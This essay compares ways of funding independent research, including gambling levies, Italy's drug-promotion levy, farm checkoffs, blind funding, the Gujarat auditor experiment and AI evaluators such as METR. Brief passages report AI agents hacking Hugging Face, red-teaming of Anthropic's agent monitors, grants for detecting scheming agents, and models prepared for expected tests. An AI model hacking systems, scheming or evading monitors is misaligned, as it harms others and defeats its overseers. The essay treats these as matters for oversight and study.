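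The awards look less friendly to the industry than Prochaska feared. Heather Wardle of the University of Glasgow leads the new centre, which involves three other universities and will coordinate 19 smaller partnerships. UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* lists gambling in sport and video games and the "structural drivers" of harm among the partnerships' topics. One award supports the further development and evaluation of a school programme that challenges the industry's "gamble responsibly" message, according to London South Bank University's *New funding for gambling harm programme built on lived experience and evidence* (2026). UKRI has also funded 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence and four policy fellows. It is too early to know what any of the larger projects will find, or how ministers and operators will respond.

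UKRI has been slow to commit the money. The centre's £10 million, the £1.5 million for rapid reviews and 19 partnerships at £150,000 each would come to about £14 million, well below the first year's £22.1 million. The £150,000 figure comes from the University of St Andrews' *Funding awarded for new national research programme on gambling harms*, but other partnerships may have received different amounts. The St Andrews team will use its year to prepare a bid for £5 million over four years. Funding all 19 at that level would take almost £24 million a year, more than the entire research share. Most of them will therefore have to compete for their next grant, and UKRI will decide who gets it.

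Researchers also disagree about what to do with people who took industry money under the old system. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, said it was good practice to make them wait five years. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that it was "hard to think of any gambling researcher" without GambleAware funding. Cassidy's rule would protect the new programme from researchers' loyalty to past funders, but it would also exclude nearly everyone who knows the subject. UKRI relies on peer review and its conflict of interest rules instead. It could reduce the risk while excluding fewer experts by bringing in reviewers from abroad who had never depended on British gambling money.

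The levy did not give researchers the companies' data on how people gamble. According to CLOSER, a group of British long-term population studies, a House of Lords committee had recommended that companies make this data freely available. The government only asked UKRI to encourage data sharing. SBC News (2025) reported that in 2025 a committee of MPs was still worried that the companies knew much more than anyone else.

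The levy also does not protect research from the government. The same department is responsible for gambling policy and for the levy. When asked what kept the programme free of industry influence, the gambling minister pointed to the spending bodies' own governance and conflict of interest policies and to a board that oversees the levy (Twycross (2026), in *Gambling*). Vixio's *GambleAware’s Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* reports fears that research could become politicised. There is no sign that ministers have suppressed a study, but the people who oversee the money would not welcome a finding that the department's own rules had failed.

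### GambleAware's closure

GambleAware had campaigned for a compulsory levy but hoped to remain the body that spent the money, according to SBC News (2026). The government gave that job to public bodies instead, and the charity closed on 31 March 2026.

In a letter to MPs the day before, its chief executive, Anna Hargrave, warned that "no entity will be operating as system leader" once the charity had gone. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026) summarises her complaints. The new bodies had made decisions late and had not fully taken up GambleAware's offers of help. NHS England, which was itself being dismantled, had rejected a single system for clinical records, so services might lose track of patients at risk of suicide. Important datasets might also disappear.

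GambleAware has reason to defend the old system because it lost its role, but there is other evidence that the changeover was rushed. The culture department (DCMS) published *Gambling Levy Transition Fund* (2026), which gives details of an emergency fund for affected organisations, only five days before GambleAware closed. GambleAware had distributed £8.3 million in its last year to keep the system stable.

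Some charities that had refused industry money then failed to get levy money. OHID awarded £25.4 million for prevention in England in April 2026, including to GamCare and YGAM, which had both taken industry donations. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion piece, complained that officials had turned down independent groups for unexplained eligibility or due diligence reasons, while charities with healthy reserves from years of industry funding were approved. Gamban, whose software blocks gambling websites, lost its funding because it was a limited company.

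OHID later changed some of these decisions, adding seven organisations to the prevention fund in November 2026, including Gamban and Chapter One, the school programme run by the campaigning charity Gambling with Lives (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). Nobody has shown that operators influenced the original choices. But financial checks can favour charities that the industry used to support, even after the donations have ended. An AI levy could have the same problem if it required applicants to have large reserves or a long record of grants, because AI companies may have provided both.

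### Italy's levy on drug promotion

Italy has used a levy to pay for research that drug companies had little reason to fund. A 2003 law requires them to contribute 5 percent of their yearly spending on promotion, and a further 2 percent was added later, according to *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)*. The levy raised roughly €40 million a year in its early years. Part of the money pays for patients to receive drugs for rare diseases, and part goes to research, drug safety and independent information. The Italian Medicines Agency, which regulates drugs, chooses the studies through open competitions.

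Promotional spending is a clever base for the levy, because a company that spends more on persuading doctors also pays more towards independent evidence. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom* calls the levy an "attractive model" for counterbalancing the industry's influence on clinical studies. But companies can reduce their bills by promoting less or by classifying promotion as something else.

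The agency funded 282 studies through nine competitions between 2005 and 2018. One of them, ShortHER, tested whether nine weeks of the expensive drug trastuzumab worked as well as a year for women with a common type of breast cancer. The manufacturer had no commercial reason to test whether patients needed much less of its drug. Shorter treatment caused fewer heart problems, but the trial did not show that it worked as well, so the result did the company little harm.

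Another trial, TOSCA.IT, gave more than 3,000 people with diabetes either pioglitazone or an older, cheaper sulfonylurea. The rate of heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events did not differ significantly between the two groups. Pioglitazone caused fewer episodes of low blood sugar, but the results did not support marketing it as better for the heart. Both trials addressed questions that mattered to patients and health services, and companies had to keep paying the levy whatever the results were.

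Independence from companies did not ensure that research was published quickly, or at all. A ten-year follow-up of the rare-disease studies found that researchers had published 39 of 62, and half of those took more than six years to appear. Unpublished trials can distort the evidence even when no company has suppressed them. The agency could have reduced the problem by withholding the final payment until the results were public.

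The programme also slowed. It held nine competitions in 14 years, so at least five years had none, though companies still owed the levy every year. In its first three years the agency approved 64 projects on rare diseases for €13.7 million, according to *Italian program for independent research on drugs*. By 2018 the total had reached 111 projects and €43.5 million. If both counts use the same definition, the agency approved only 47 more projects in the next 11 years, but gave each about three times as much on average. Larger grants can pay for better trials, but researchers could no longer count on a regular chance to apply.

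### Farm levies that the payers govern

Some levies are meant to help the industry that pays them. According to a written answer in the UK Parliament, British bookmakers pay 10 percent of any gross profits above £500,000 from British horse racing, and this raised £108 million last year. The money supports racing, horse breeding and veterinary science. Many countries charge farmers a similar levy, because a single farmer has little reason to pay for research that all the neighbours can use.

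In the United States these levies are called checkoffs. Cattle owners, for example, pay $1 each time they sell an animal. Congress authorises each programme, and a board of producers spends the money on advertising and research. The Secretary of Agriculture appoints the board from the industry's nominees and oversees its work. The boards may not use the money to lobby, but their members come from businesses that want to sell more beef, milk or eggs.

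Making every egg producer pay a research levy does nothing to prevent misleading conclusions if egg producers also direct the spending. In 2021 Neal Barnard and colleagues reviewed studies of how eggs affect cholesterol and found that the conclusions did not match the study's own results in 49 percent of industry-funded trials, compared with 13 percent of other trials. The board that spends the egg levy is a major funder of such research. Barnard leads a group that promotes vegan diets, so his review needs independent confirmation, but drug trials show a similar pattern.

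Australia puts more emphasis on research. It has 15 rural research and development corporations, most of them funded by levies on particular products. Grain growers pay about 1 percent of the value of their crops. The government matches each industry's research spending, generally up to 0.5 percent of the value of its output. Wool growers vote on their own levy rate and can choose zero.

The system has advantages because farmers know which pests and diseases cost them most and can reject a corporation that wastes their money. But the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, warned in 2011 that the corporations had little reason to fund research that mainly benefited the wider public. It proposed cutting the matching payments and creating a separate public-interest research body. The government rejected the main proposals. Australia therefore still supplies public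 money, much as the US government does at the Health Effects Institute, but the farmers don't have to satisfy a sponsor with opposing interests.

AI developers could use a levy like this to fund research they all want, such as better ways to make models reliable. It would be a poor way to fund research into whether their products are too dangerous to release, because they have a stake in the findings, as egg producers do in research on cholesterol.

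### Compelled payments in American courts

American companies have challenged farm levies under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people pay for speech they disagree with. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a mushroom producer objected to a levy of up to one cent a pound. Most of the money paid for advertisements that promoted mushrooms in general, while the company wanted to persuade customers that its own were better. The Supreme Court ruled for the company by six votes to three. It distinguished an earlier case, in which fruit growers had to pay for joint advertising as part of a much wider system of market regulation, because the mushroom levy served hardly any purpose except advertising.

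Four years later the Court upheld the beef checkoff in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), again by six votes to three. Cattle producers objected to paying for advertisements such as "Beef. It's What's for Dinner". The Court held that the advertisements were government speech, because Congress had set the overall message and the Secretary of Agriculture had the final say over every word. People cannot refuse to pay for the government's speech merely because they disagree with it. The dissenting justices objected that viewers could not tell that the government was speaking.

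The beef levy survived because officials controlled the message, but a levy for independent research should keep officials away from the findings. Legal challenges can also lead to more official control. When ranchers later challenged the use of levy money by state beef councils, the Department of Agriculture signed agreements that gave it more control over what the councils published. A federal appeals court accepted the arrangement in 2021.

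A research levy would probably be easier to defend than an advertising levy because it would pay for experiments rather than slogans. The Supreme Court has also let a public university charge students a compulsory fee that supports student groups they may disagree with, provided it distributes the money without regard to the groups' views (*Board of Regents v. Southworth*, 2000). Congress could apply that principle by having independent experts choose research on scientific merit. Alternatively, it could impose an ordinary tax and fund the research from the general budget. That would be safer in court, but the research body would have to ask Congress for money every year.

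### When earmarked money doesn't reach researchers

A government short of money may spend an earmarked levy on something other than its stated purpose. American states were free to spend their tobacco settlement money on other things, and they spent most of it that way. California's voters tried to prevent this kind of diversion in 1988 by approving Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a packet of cigarettes and reserved 5 percent of the proceeds for research on tobacco-related disease and 20 percent for health education.

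In the mid-1990s California's governor and legislature moved money from both accounts to medical care for people on low incomes, for which voters had set aside other parts of the tax. Health groups sued, and the courts ruled that the diversions were illegal. The restriction worked only because the law stated the shares precisely and someone was willing to go to court. Britain's gambling levy gives research weaker protection. The Gambling Act limits the money to purposes connected with gambling harm, but the government sets the research share, so ministers could reduce it and still keep the promise to spend the whole levy on gambling harm.

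A government can also collect money for a purpose and then fail to spend it. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards permanent storage of their waste, but the government never built the storage site. A federal court ordered it to stop charging, and when the payments ended in 2014 the fund held more than $30 billion.

A research levy is less likely to build up such a large surplus, but it could easily raise money faster than a small field can use it well. The law should let the research body carry unspent money over to later years and require it to publish the balance. Refunding the surplus to the companies would seem fairer to them, but they would then gain from every delay in the research.

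## Blind funding and random assignment

A levy can force a company to pay for research, but a researcher may still know which company a result would help and hope to work for it later. Blind funding hides the source of the money from the researcher, its destination from the sponsor, or both. Random assignment breaks the connection between researcher and company by assigning at random who examines which company. The most detailed proposals for blind funding come from medicine, and the best experiment on random assignment comes from pollution control in India.

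### A testing institute paid for by drug companies

Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is effective as well as safe before they can sell it. They run or commission the trials themselves. Rodwin (2015), in *Independent Drug Testing to Ensure Drug Safety and Efficacy*, points out that the company chooses the researchers, who depend on it for income and report to it rather than to the FDA. Many of these researchers work for contract research organisations, which run trials for a fee. The philosopher Arthur Schafer argued in 2004 that contractors known for favourable results would flourish, while more scrupulous ones would probably go out of business.

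Several critics have proposed taking the choice of researcher away from the company. In 2003 Sheldon Krimsky called for a National Institute for Drug Testing, which would receive the industry's money and organise the trials. Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wanted an independent agency within NIH. Schafer suggested that a company with a new drug should give all the money for a trial to an independent institute, which would assign the work to qualified university and hospital researchers. Unlike Italy's levy on drug promotion, this plan would make each company pay for a test of its own product.

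The idea is much older than these versions. In four series of hearings between 1960 and 1980, senators heard evidence that regulation was failing to keep company-run trials reliable. Independent testing has been neglected for more than half a century, which Rodwin blames on the industry's opposition. The companies had some legitimate reasons to object. They use early trials to decide how to develop a drug, and they could lose years of patent protection while waiting for an outside institute to arrange each one. This objection is weaker for the large final trials, which doctors and regulators rely on most.

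### Robertson's "money blind"

Christopher Robertson, a law professor, proposed a version that would not need a new institute. He had already suggested a similar device for lawsuits, in which an intermediary would choose expert witnesses who gave their opinions without knowing which side had asked. Robertson (2011), in *The Money Blind*, applied this to biomedical research and suggested NIH as a possible intermediary. The procedure has four main steps:

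1. A company states a hypothesis about its product, for example that a drug prevents strokes, and gives the intermediary money to test it.
2. The intermediary checks whether the company's conditions and budget are reasonable.
3. The intermediary chooses the researchers without telling the company who they are or telling them whose money it is.
4. The researchers design the study and carry it out.

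The second step is necessary because a company can bias a safety study by paying too little for it. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in 1,000, a trial of 300 people has only about a 26 percent chance of including at least one case, while a trial of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. The smaller trial could be run honestly and still make the drug look safe.

Robertson also described a variant in which a scientist takes an idea to the intermediary, which asks the company to fund it without revealing the scientist's name or the exact design. This lets outsiders raise questions that the company would not have asked, though the company can still refuse to fund one that worries it.

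Robertson (2016) explains in *Why Blinding?* that blinding divides a task among people who each have only some of the information. Together they can finish the work, but nobody has the combination of facts that would produce the bias. Disclosure, by contrast, leaves the bias in place.

Robertson hoped that medical journals would require the scheme for industry-funded studies. If they did not, he argued, the government could make it a condition of federal funding or impose it directly without violating the First Amendment. Neither the journals nor the government has done so on any scale. In *Unreliable Biomedical Science, and a Solution?* (2013), Robertson acknowledged that independent testing still had no large-scale source of funding.

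### What blinding leaves exposed

Blinding works best against researchers' wish to please a sponsor. In *To Support Physician Decision-Making, Re-Evaluate Industry Funding Of Science* (2015), Robertson lists choices that scientists make long before peer review, such as which patients, doses, outcome measures and statistical tests to use. Most of these choices are defensible on their own. But researchers who want another contract have a reason to choose whatever suits the sponsor, and they lose most of that reason if the sponsor cannot give them another contract. Blinding would also have stopped the tobacco companies' lawyers from funding scientists whose views they already knew.

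However, in the main version of the scheme the company still chooses the question, so it could send the intermediary only the hypotheses it expects to do well and leave out the ones that might reveal harm.

Researchers can also often guess who is paying. A patented drug usually has one manufacturer, so hiding the manufacturer's name from the people testing it achieves little, and the same is true of a study of a particular AI model. The sponsor of a study of AI models in general would be harder to guess, but there are only a few frontier developers, and they share many interests. Researchers who found that a widely used training method was dangerous could expect to upset every possible sponsor, so it would hardly matter which one had paid. Preventing companies from choosing their researchers is therefore probably more useful than concealing who the sponsor is.

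Even that protection weakens once the researchers publish, because the company learns their names and can then offer them consulting work or a job. This is a serious problem in AI safety, where the developers are also major employers.

The intermediary is not blinded and can have its own biases. Robertson considered the FDA a riskier choice of intermediary than NIH because the drug industry might gain too much influence over it. NIH also had plenty of experience choosing research, and in 2010 it awarded 14,600 grants from 65,000 applications. But the moderate-drinking trial later showed that NIH officials could court an industry. An intermediary funded by companies' fees would also depend on those companies coming back, unless the law required them to use it.

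### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that such arrangements change what people report comes from an experiment with factory inspections. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions.

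The rules already required auditors to have technical qualifications and to be recertified every two years. Auditors could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

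The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings during unannounced visits, typically within about ten days. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
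- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged the gaps for water pollutants and for air pollutants separately, then took the mean of the two. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

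#### Effects on reports and pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Most of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

| | Old system | New system |
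|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, from auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, from back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The last row shows a fall of about 80 percent. Duflo and colleagues could check whether this was because better auditors were more likely to join the new system, since some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they worked under the new system. Firms that filed false reports for clients under the old system filed much more accurate ones for clients under the new one.

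Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The size of the reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

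Factories had a reason to respond because the regulator used its powers. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity at least once to about one in ten of them. More honest reports would probably have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

#### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately and every factory in the programme got all the parts. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody back-checked the audits, and an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency if factories chose their own auditors. A fee that did not cover the cost of measurement would encourage auditors to make up the numbers.

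Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that checking and pay contributed to the results. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when their pay began to depend on accuracy, while the pollution reported under the old system hardly changed. Auditors of factories under the old system also became more accurate after a surprise back-check. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that random assignment works by itself.

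Money raised for the study also funded the central pool, so the factories in the programme did not pay for their audits. The study therefore did not test whether an intermediary would stay firm if it depended on the factories' money.

### From audits to research

Auditors in Gujarat measured a fixed list of pollutants against legal limits, and others could repeat the measurements within days. The closest equivalent in AI is a standard test of a model, such as a measure of how often it gives dangerous instructions. A public body, perhaps the proposed AI Assessment Fund, could assign qualified third-party evaluators at random, pay them a fixed fee and have others repeat a fifth of the tests. For this to work, the developer would have to keep the same version of the model available, and the second test would have to be unannounced. Factories knew when the auditors were coming and could run their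 pollution controls that day, and a developer could similarly prepare a model for a test it expected.

The results apply much less well to open-ended research. A team that wants to know whether a training method teaches models to deceive has to decide what counts as deception and how to look for it, and another good team might reasonably decide differently. Paying researchers to agree with a second team would then penalise anyone who found something others had missed. Random assignment is also wasteful when only a few people have the right skills or when the best projects begin with a researcher's own idea.

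A research funder could still borrow some of the design by paying researchers the same amount whatever they found and choosing a random share of finished studies for other scientists to reanalyse. The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis of the fine-particle studies took years, but it shows that such checks are possible. Random selection would also stop critics from demanding reanalysis only of results they disliked. But a reanalysis can test only a study that someone chose to do, so neither measure would help with neglected questions.

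### What credibility is worth to a sponsor

A company might accept blind funding voluntarily if it made people trust the results more. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested how much a trial's stated funder affects doctors' trust in it. The researchers sent summaries of trials of three invented drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 responded. They randomly varied the quality of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company, NIH or no funder.

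The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they also rated industry-funded trials lower at every level of quality. Their odds of being more willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when NIH had (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71). So a company that funded an excellent trial lost some of the benefit because its name was attached. The journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, thought this unfair and responded with an editorial, "Believe the Data".

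Robertson (2012), in *Conflicts of Interest*, draws the more useful conclusion that a company with a safe and effective drug may have a rational interest in blinding its own funding. The company gains if

chance of a good result when blind × value of that result > chance of a good result otherwise × value of that result

The Cochrane review's risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results gives a rough idea of how much a company gives up by funding trials blind. If giving up control removed that whole advantage, a favourable blind result would have to be worth at least 27 percent more to the company than one from a trial it controlled. A company with an excellent drug would give up less, because its drug should do well in anyone's trial.

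It is uncertain whether doctors trust independent trials that much more. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a later randomised trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* tested Dutch psychiatrists with a trial of an invented antipsychotic and found that naming industry as the funder did not change how credible they found it. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received company money found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. The American study compared industry money with NIH money and did not test whether doctors would trust company money that had passed through a blind intermediary.

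If readers hardly discount sponsored research, even an honest company gains little from giving up control of it. If they discount it heavily, companies with good products will volunteer first and those with something to hide will stay out for as long as they can, so a voluntary scheme would begin with the products that least need independent testing.

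## Pooled funds and evaluators supported by AI developers and their investors

In 2023 four AI developers voluntarily set up a pooled fund and chose an outside organisation to run it, a weaker form of separation than blind funding. By 2025 their industry association was running the fund instead.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, an association they had founded that summer. The fund began with over $10 million in commitments. Part of this came from Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and from the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. The announcement did not give the size of their share. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), Packard had not yet formally committed its money.

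Earlier that year the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* calls the fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment". The founders also chose its main subject, new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy that worked on subjects such as climate, food and public health, would administer the grants. It would have the support of an advisory committee of people from outside the industry, experienced grant-makers and experts from AI companies. Company experts could therefore advise on the grants, but the companies did not run the fund.

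The AI Safety Fund awarded its first grants in April 2024 to researchers it had approached. They could study only models already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This restriction avoided the difficulty of giving outsiders access to unreleased models, but it meant that any danger the researchers found had already reached the public.

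The second round was an open competition. The fund invited proposals in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and received more than 100. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners, who shared more than $5 million, or about $450,000 each. Sorted by title, their projects were:

| Subject | Grantees and projects |
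|---|---|
| Biology | California Institute of Technology (detecting disguised protein threats); Faculty AI (automated tests for biosecurity risks); FutureHouse (benchmarks for AI-designed experiments); SecureBio (whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm) |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University (how people perform with and without AI tools); Nemesys Insights (a benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people); University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (risks from agents that use computers) |
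| Behaviour of AI systems | Apollo Research (monitors for agents that scheme against their developers); FAR.AI (the gap between models' safety and attackers' abilities); Institute for Decentralized AI (oversight of networks of agents); University of Toronto (how sanctions regulate groups of agents) |

Some of these projects could embarrass a sponsor. If SecureBio found that a popular model could carry out most of the steps towards a biological attack, the model's developer would have to explain releasing it. But most projects in the first two groups are about what people might do with AI, which developers can present as a problem they share with governments. Apollo's project comes closest to examining whether the models themselves are untrustworthy, and it aims to build a monitor, which developers would presumably want. None of the titles suggests a study of whether a particular company's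 training methods or safety decisions are sound.

### When the administrator closed

On 12 May 2025 (June, according to the Forum), the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing because of a financial crisis. It had too little work coming in, and changes in American policy had made it harder for non-profits to raise money. Its chairman said it was "out of runway". Meridian planned to finish by the end of September, leaving about four months to find other organisations to take on its projects.

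The Frontier Model Forum took over administration of the AI Safety Fund from Meridian. While Meridian was in charge, the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* told applicants that Meridian administered the fund "independently". The notice of the transfer on the fund's website described the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. That connection may well help the Forum identify useful research, but the companies had appointed Meridian to keep some distance between themselves and the grants.

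It is unclear who chose the 11 winners. Applications closed in January 2025, four months before Meridian announced its closure, and the Frontier Model Forum published the results seven months after that announcement. The Forum mentions "a rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers or say whether Meridian made the final decisions. It now controls the remaining money, which is probably less than $5 million if the fund's total was only a little over $10 million. The Forum plans to spend this on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". A narrow call for proposals can produce useful answers quickly, but it also gives more influence to the people who write it, who now work for the sponsors' association.

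The arrangement had no successor as independent as Meridian. The founders could have avoided this by naming a second administrator in the original agreement, such as a university or a public research council, and requiring the money to go there if Meridian closed. There is no evidence that the companies wanted Meridian to fail or that the Forum has turned anyone down for being too critical.

Pooling would not have solved the problem, because all four sponsors would dislike many of the same findings. The philanthropists would have needed voting power over the fund's management to balance the sponsors, as EPA balances the carmakers at the Health Effects Institute.

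### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films, games and websites for parents, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in 2026 to test how safe AI products are for children. Its initial budget was $20 million a year, about twice what the AI Safety Fund had in total. Its backers include Anthropic, Pinterest, the OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit that controls OpenAI), the Walton Family Foundation and the banker Gene Sykes, as Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*.

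The institute will try to provoke harmful responses from popular AI products, publish guides for parents and develop benchmarks to help companies improve their models. Common Sense says funders have no say in its operation or research. Its advisers include a paediatrician who studies children's use of technology, a former surgeon general of California and John Giannandrea, who used to run AI strategy at Apple. Common Sense has a record of criticising the industry. It had rated ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok for risk before the institute opened, and had warned that AI companion apps posed "unacceptable risks" to young people.

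That record is a better safeguard than the promise, because parents would notice if Common Sense became gentler. But two of the institute's backers are linked to products it has to rate, and its yearly budget has to be renewed. The institute will also compare its backers' products with those of companies such as Meta and xAI, which Duffy does not name among the funders. A report that ranked ChatGPT above Grok would look suspicious even if it were accurate, and the institute could answer that suspicion only by letting other researchers repeat its tests. It should also publish how much each backer has promised and for how long.

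Common Sense compares its plan with car crash tests, which have pushed manufacturers to make safer cars since the mid-1990s, but the comparison leaves out who pays for the tests. Insurance companies fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American body that began those tests, and they lose money when cars are dangerous. AI developers, by contrast, may lose customers when a test goes badly. Insurers would be much better sponsors if they one day had to pay for the harm that chatbots do to children.

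### METR and the refusal of payment

A third-party evaluator can avoid these problems by taking no money from developers. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, has come closest to doing so. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations from frontier companies' employees or at their direction. It does accept free use of the companies' models. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organization takes no compensation for assessing risks.

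The policy mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI let outsiders examine how its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that, apart from the removals it identifies, OpenAI removed no information that was important to its conclusions. METR said it had accepted no payment for the work, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

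METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities (METR). This is some evidence of METR's independence, but not a severe test of it, because Anthropic could fix the weaknesses and take credit for inviting the attack. Anthropic would find it much harder to welcome a finding that it should not release a profitable model.

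METR can afford to refuse AI companies' money because donors have been generous. In October 2024, it announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* that it would receive about $17 million through the project, a group of philanthropic donors. In all of 2024, it received $13.6 million in contributions. In August 2026, it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Donors often spread a commitment over several years, so METR's yearly budget is not necessarily twice that amount.

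A charity that depends on donations can still run short of money or staff. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The document is voluntary and does not settle who should pay. METR could not meet the demand if every signatory wanted an unpaid review of every new model.

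### AVERI's donors

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has accepted donations that METR would have to refuse. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI to campaign for independent audits of frontier developers. By its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, and its donors included employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

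Brundage presents the employees' money as a sign that insiders are worried. "These are people who know where the bodies are buried," he said, "and who would like to see more accountability." He may well be right, since an engineer who wanted to protect a company from scrutiny would be unlikely to fund a campaign to have it audited. However, many such employees own shares in their companies, so they might support audits in general but oppose a standard that their own employer would fail. This risk is less of a problem for AVERI than for METR, which judges particular models, because AVERI mainly works on how audits should be done.

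Another of AVERI's donors, the AI Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in AVERI's work, because a company that insures AI risks would benefit from a recognised audit standard. Brundage expects insurers to demand audits before they cover businesses that rely on AI. That interest favours more scrutiny, so it partly balances the developers' influence. But an insurer might prefer a cheap standard that covers common accidents to a demanding one that covers rare disasters.

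### Evaluators that charge

Other evaluators think developers should pay. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work", as in larger and more established industries. The argument has some force, because when a charity examines a rich company's product for free, its donors pay for something the company could easily afford. Free reviews also make the number of evaluators depend on philanthropists' interest in the subject, while fees would let that number grow with the industry.

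A fee paid directly by the developer, however, recreates the problem that the Gujarat experiment found among pollution auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on one company's contracts. It compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while it was supposed to be auditing it. An assessor may also own shares in a company it used to work for, or hope to work for the company later. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable audit.

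In September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards from inside the company. It cited the urgency of the work and added, "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources." Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a customer, which is an advantage over a small non-profit. But Enron's auditor was also a large firm, and the people who manage a client's account can have strong reasons to keep it even when their employer could do without it.

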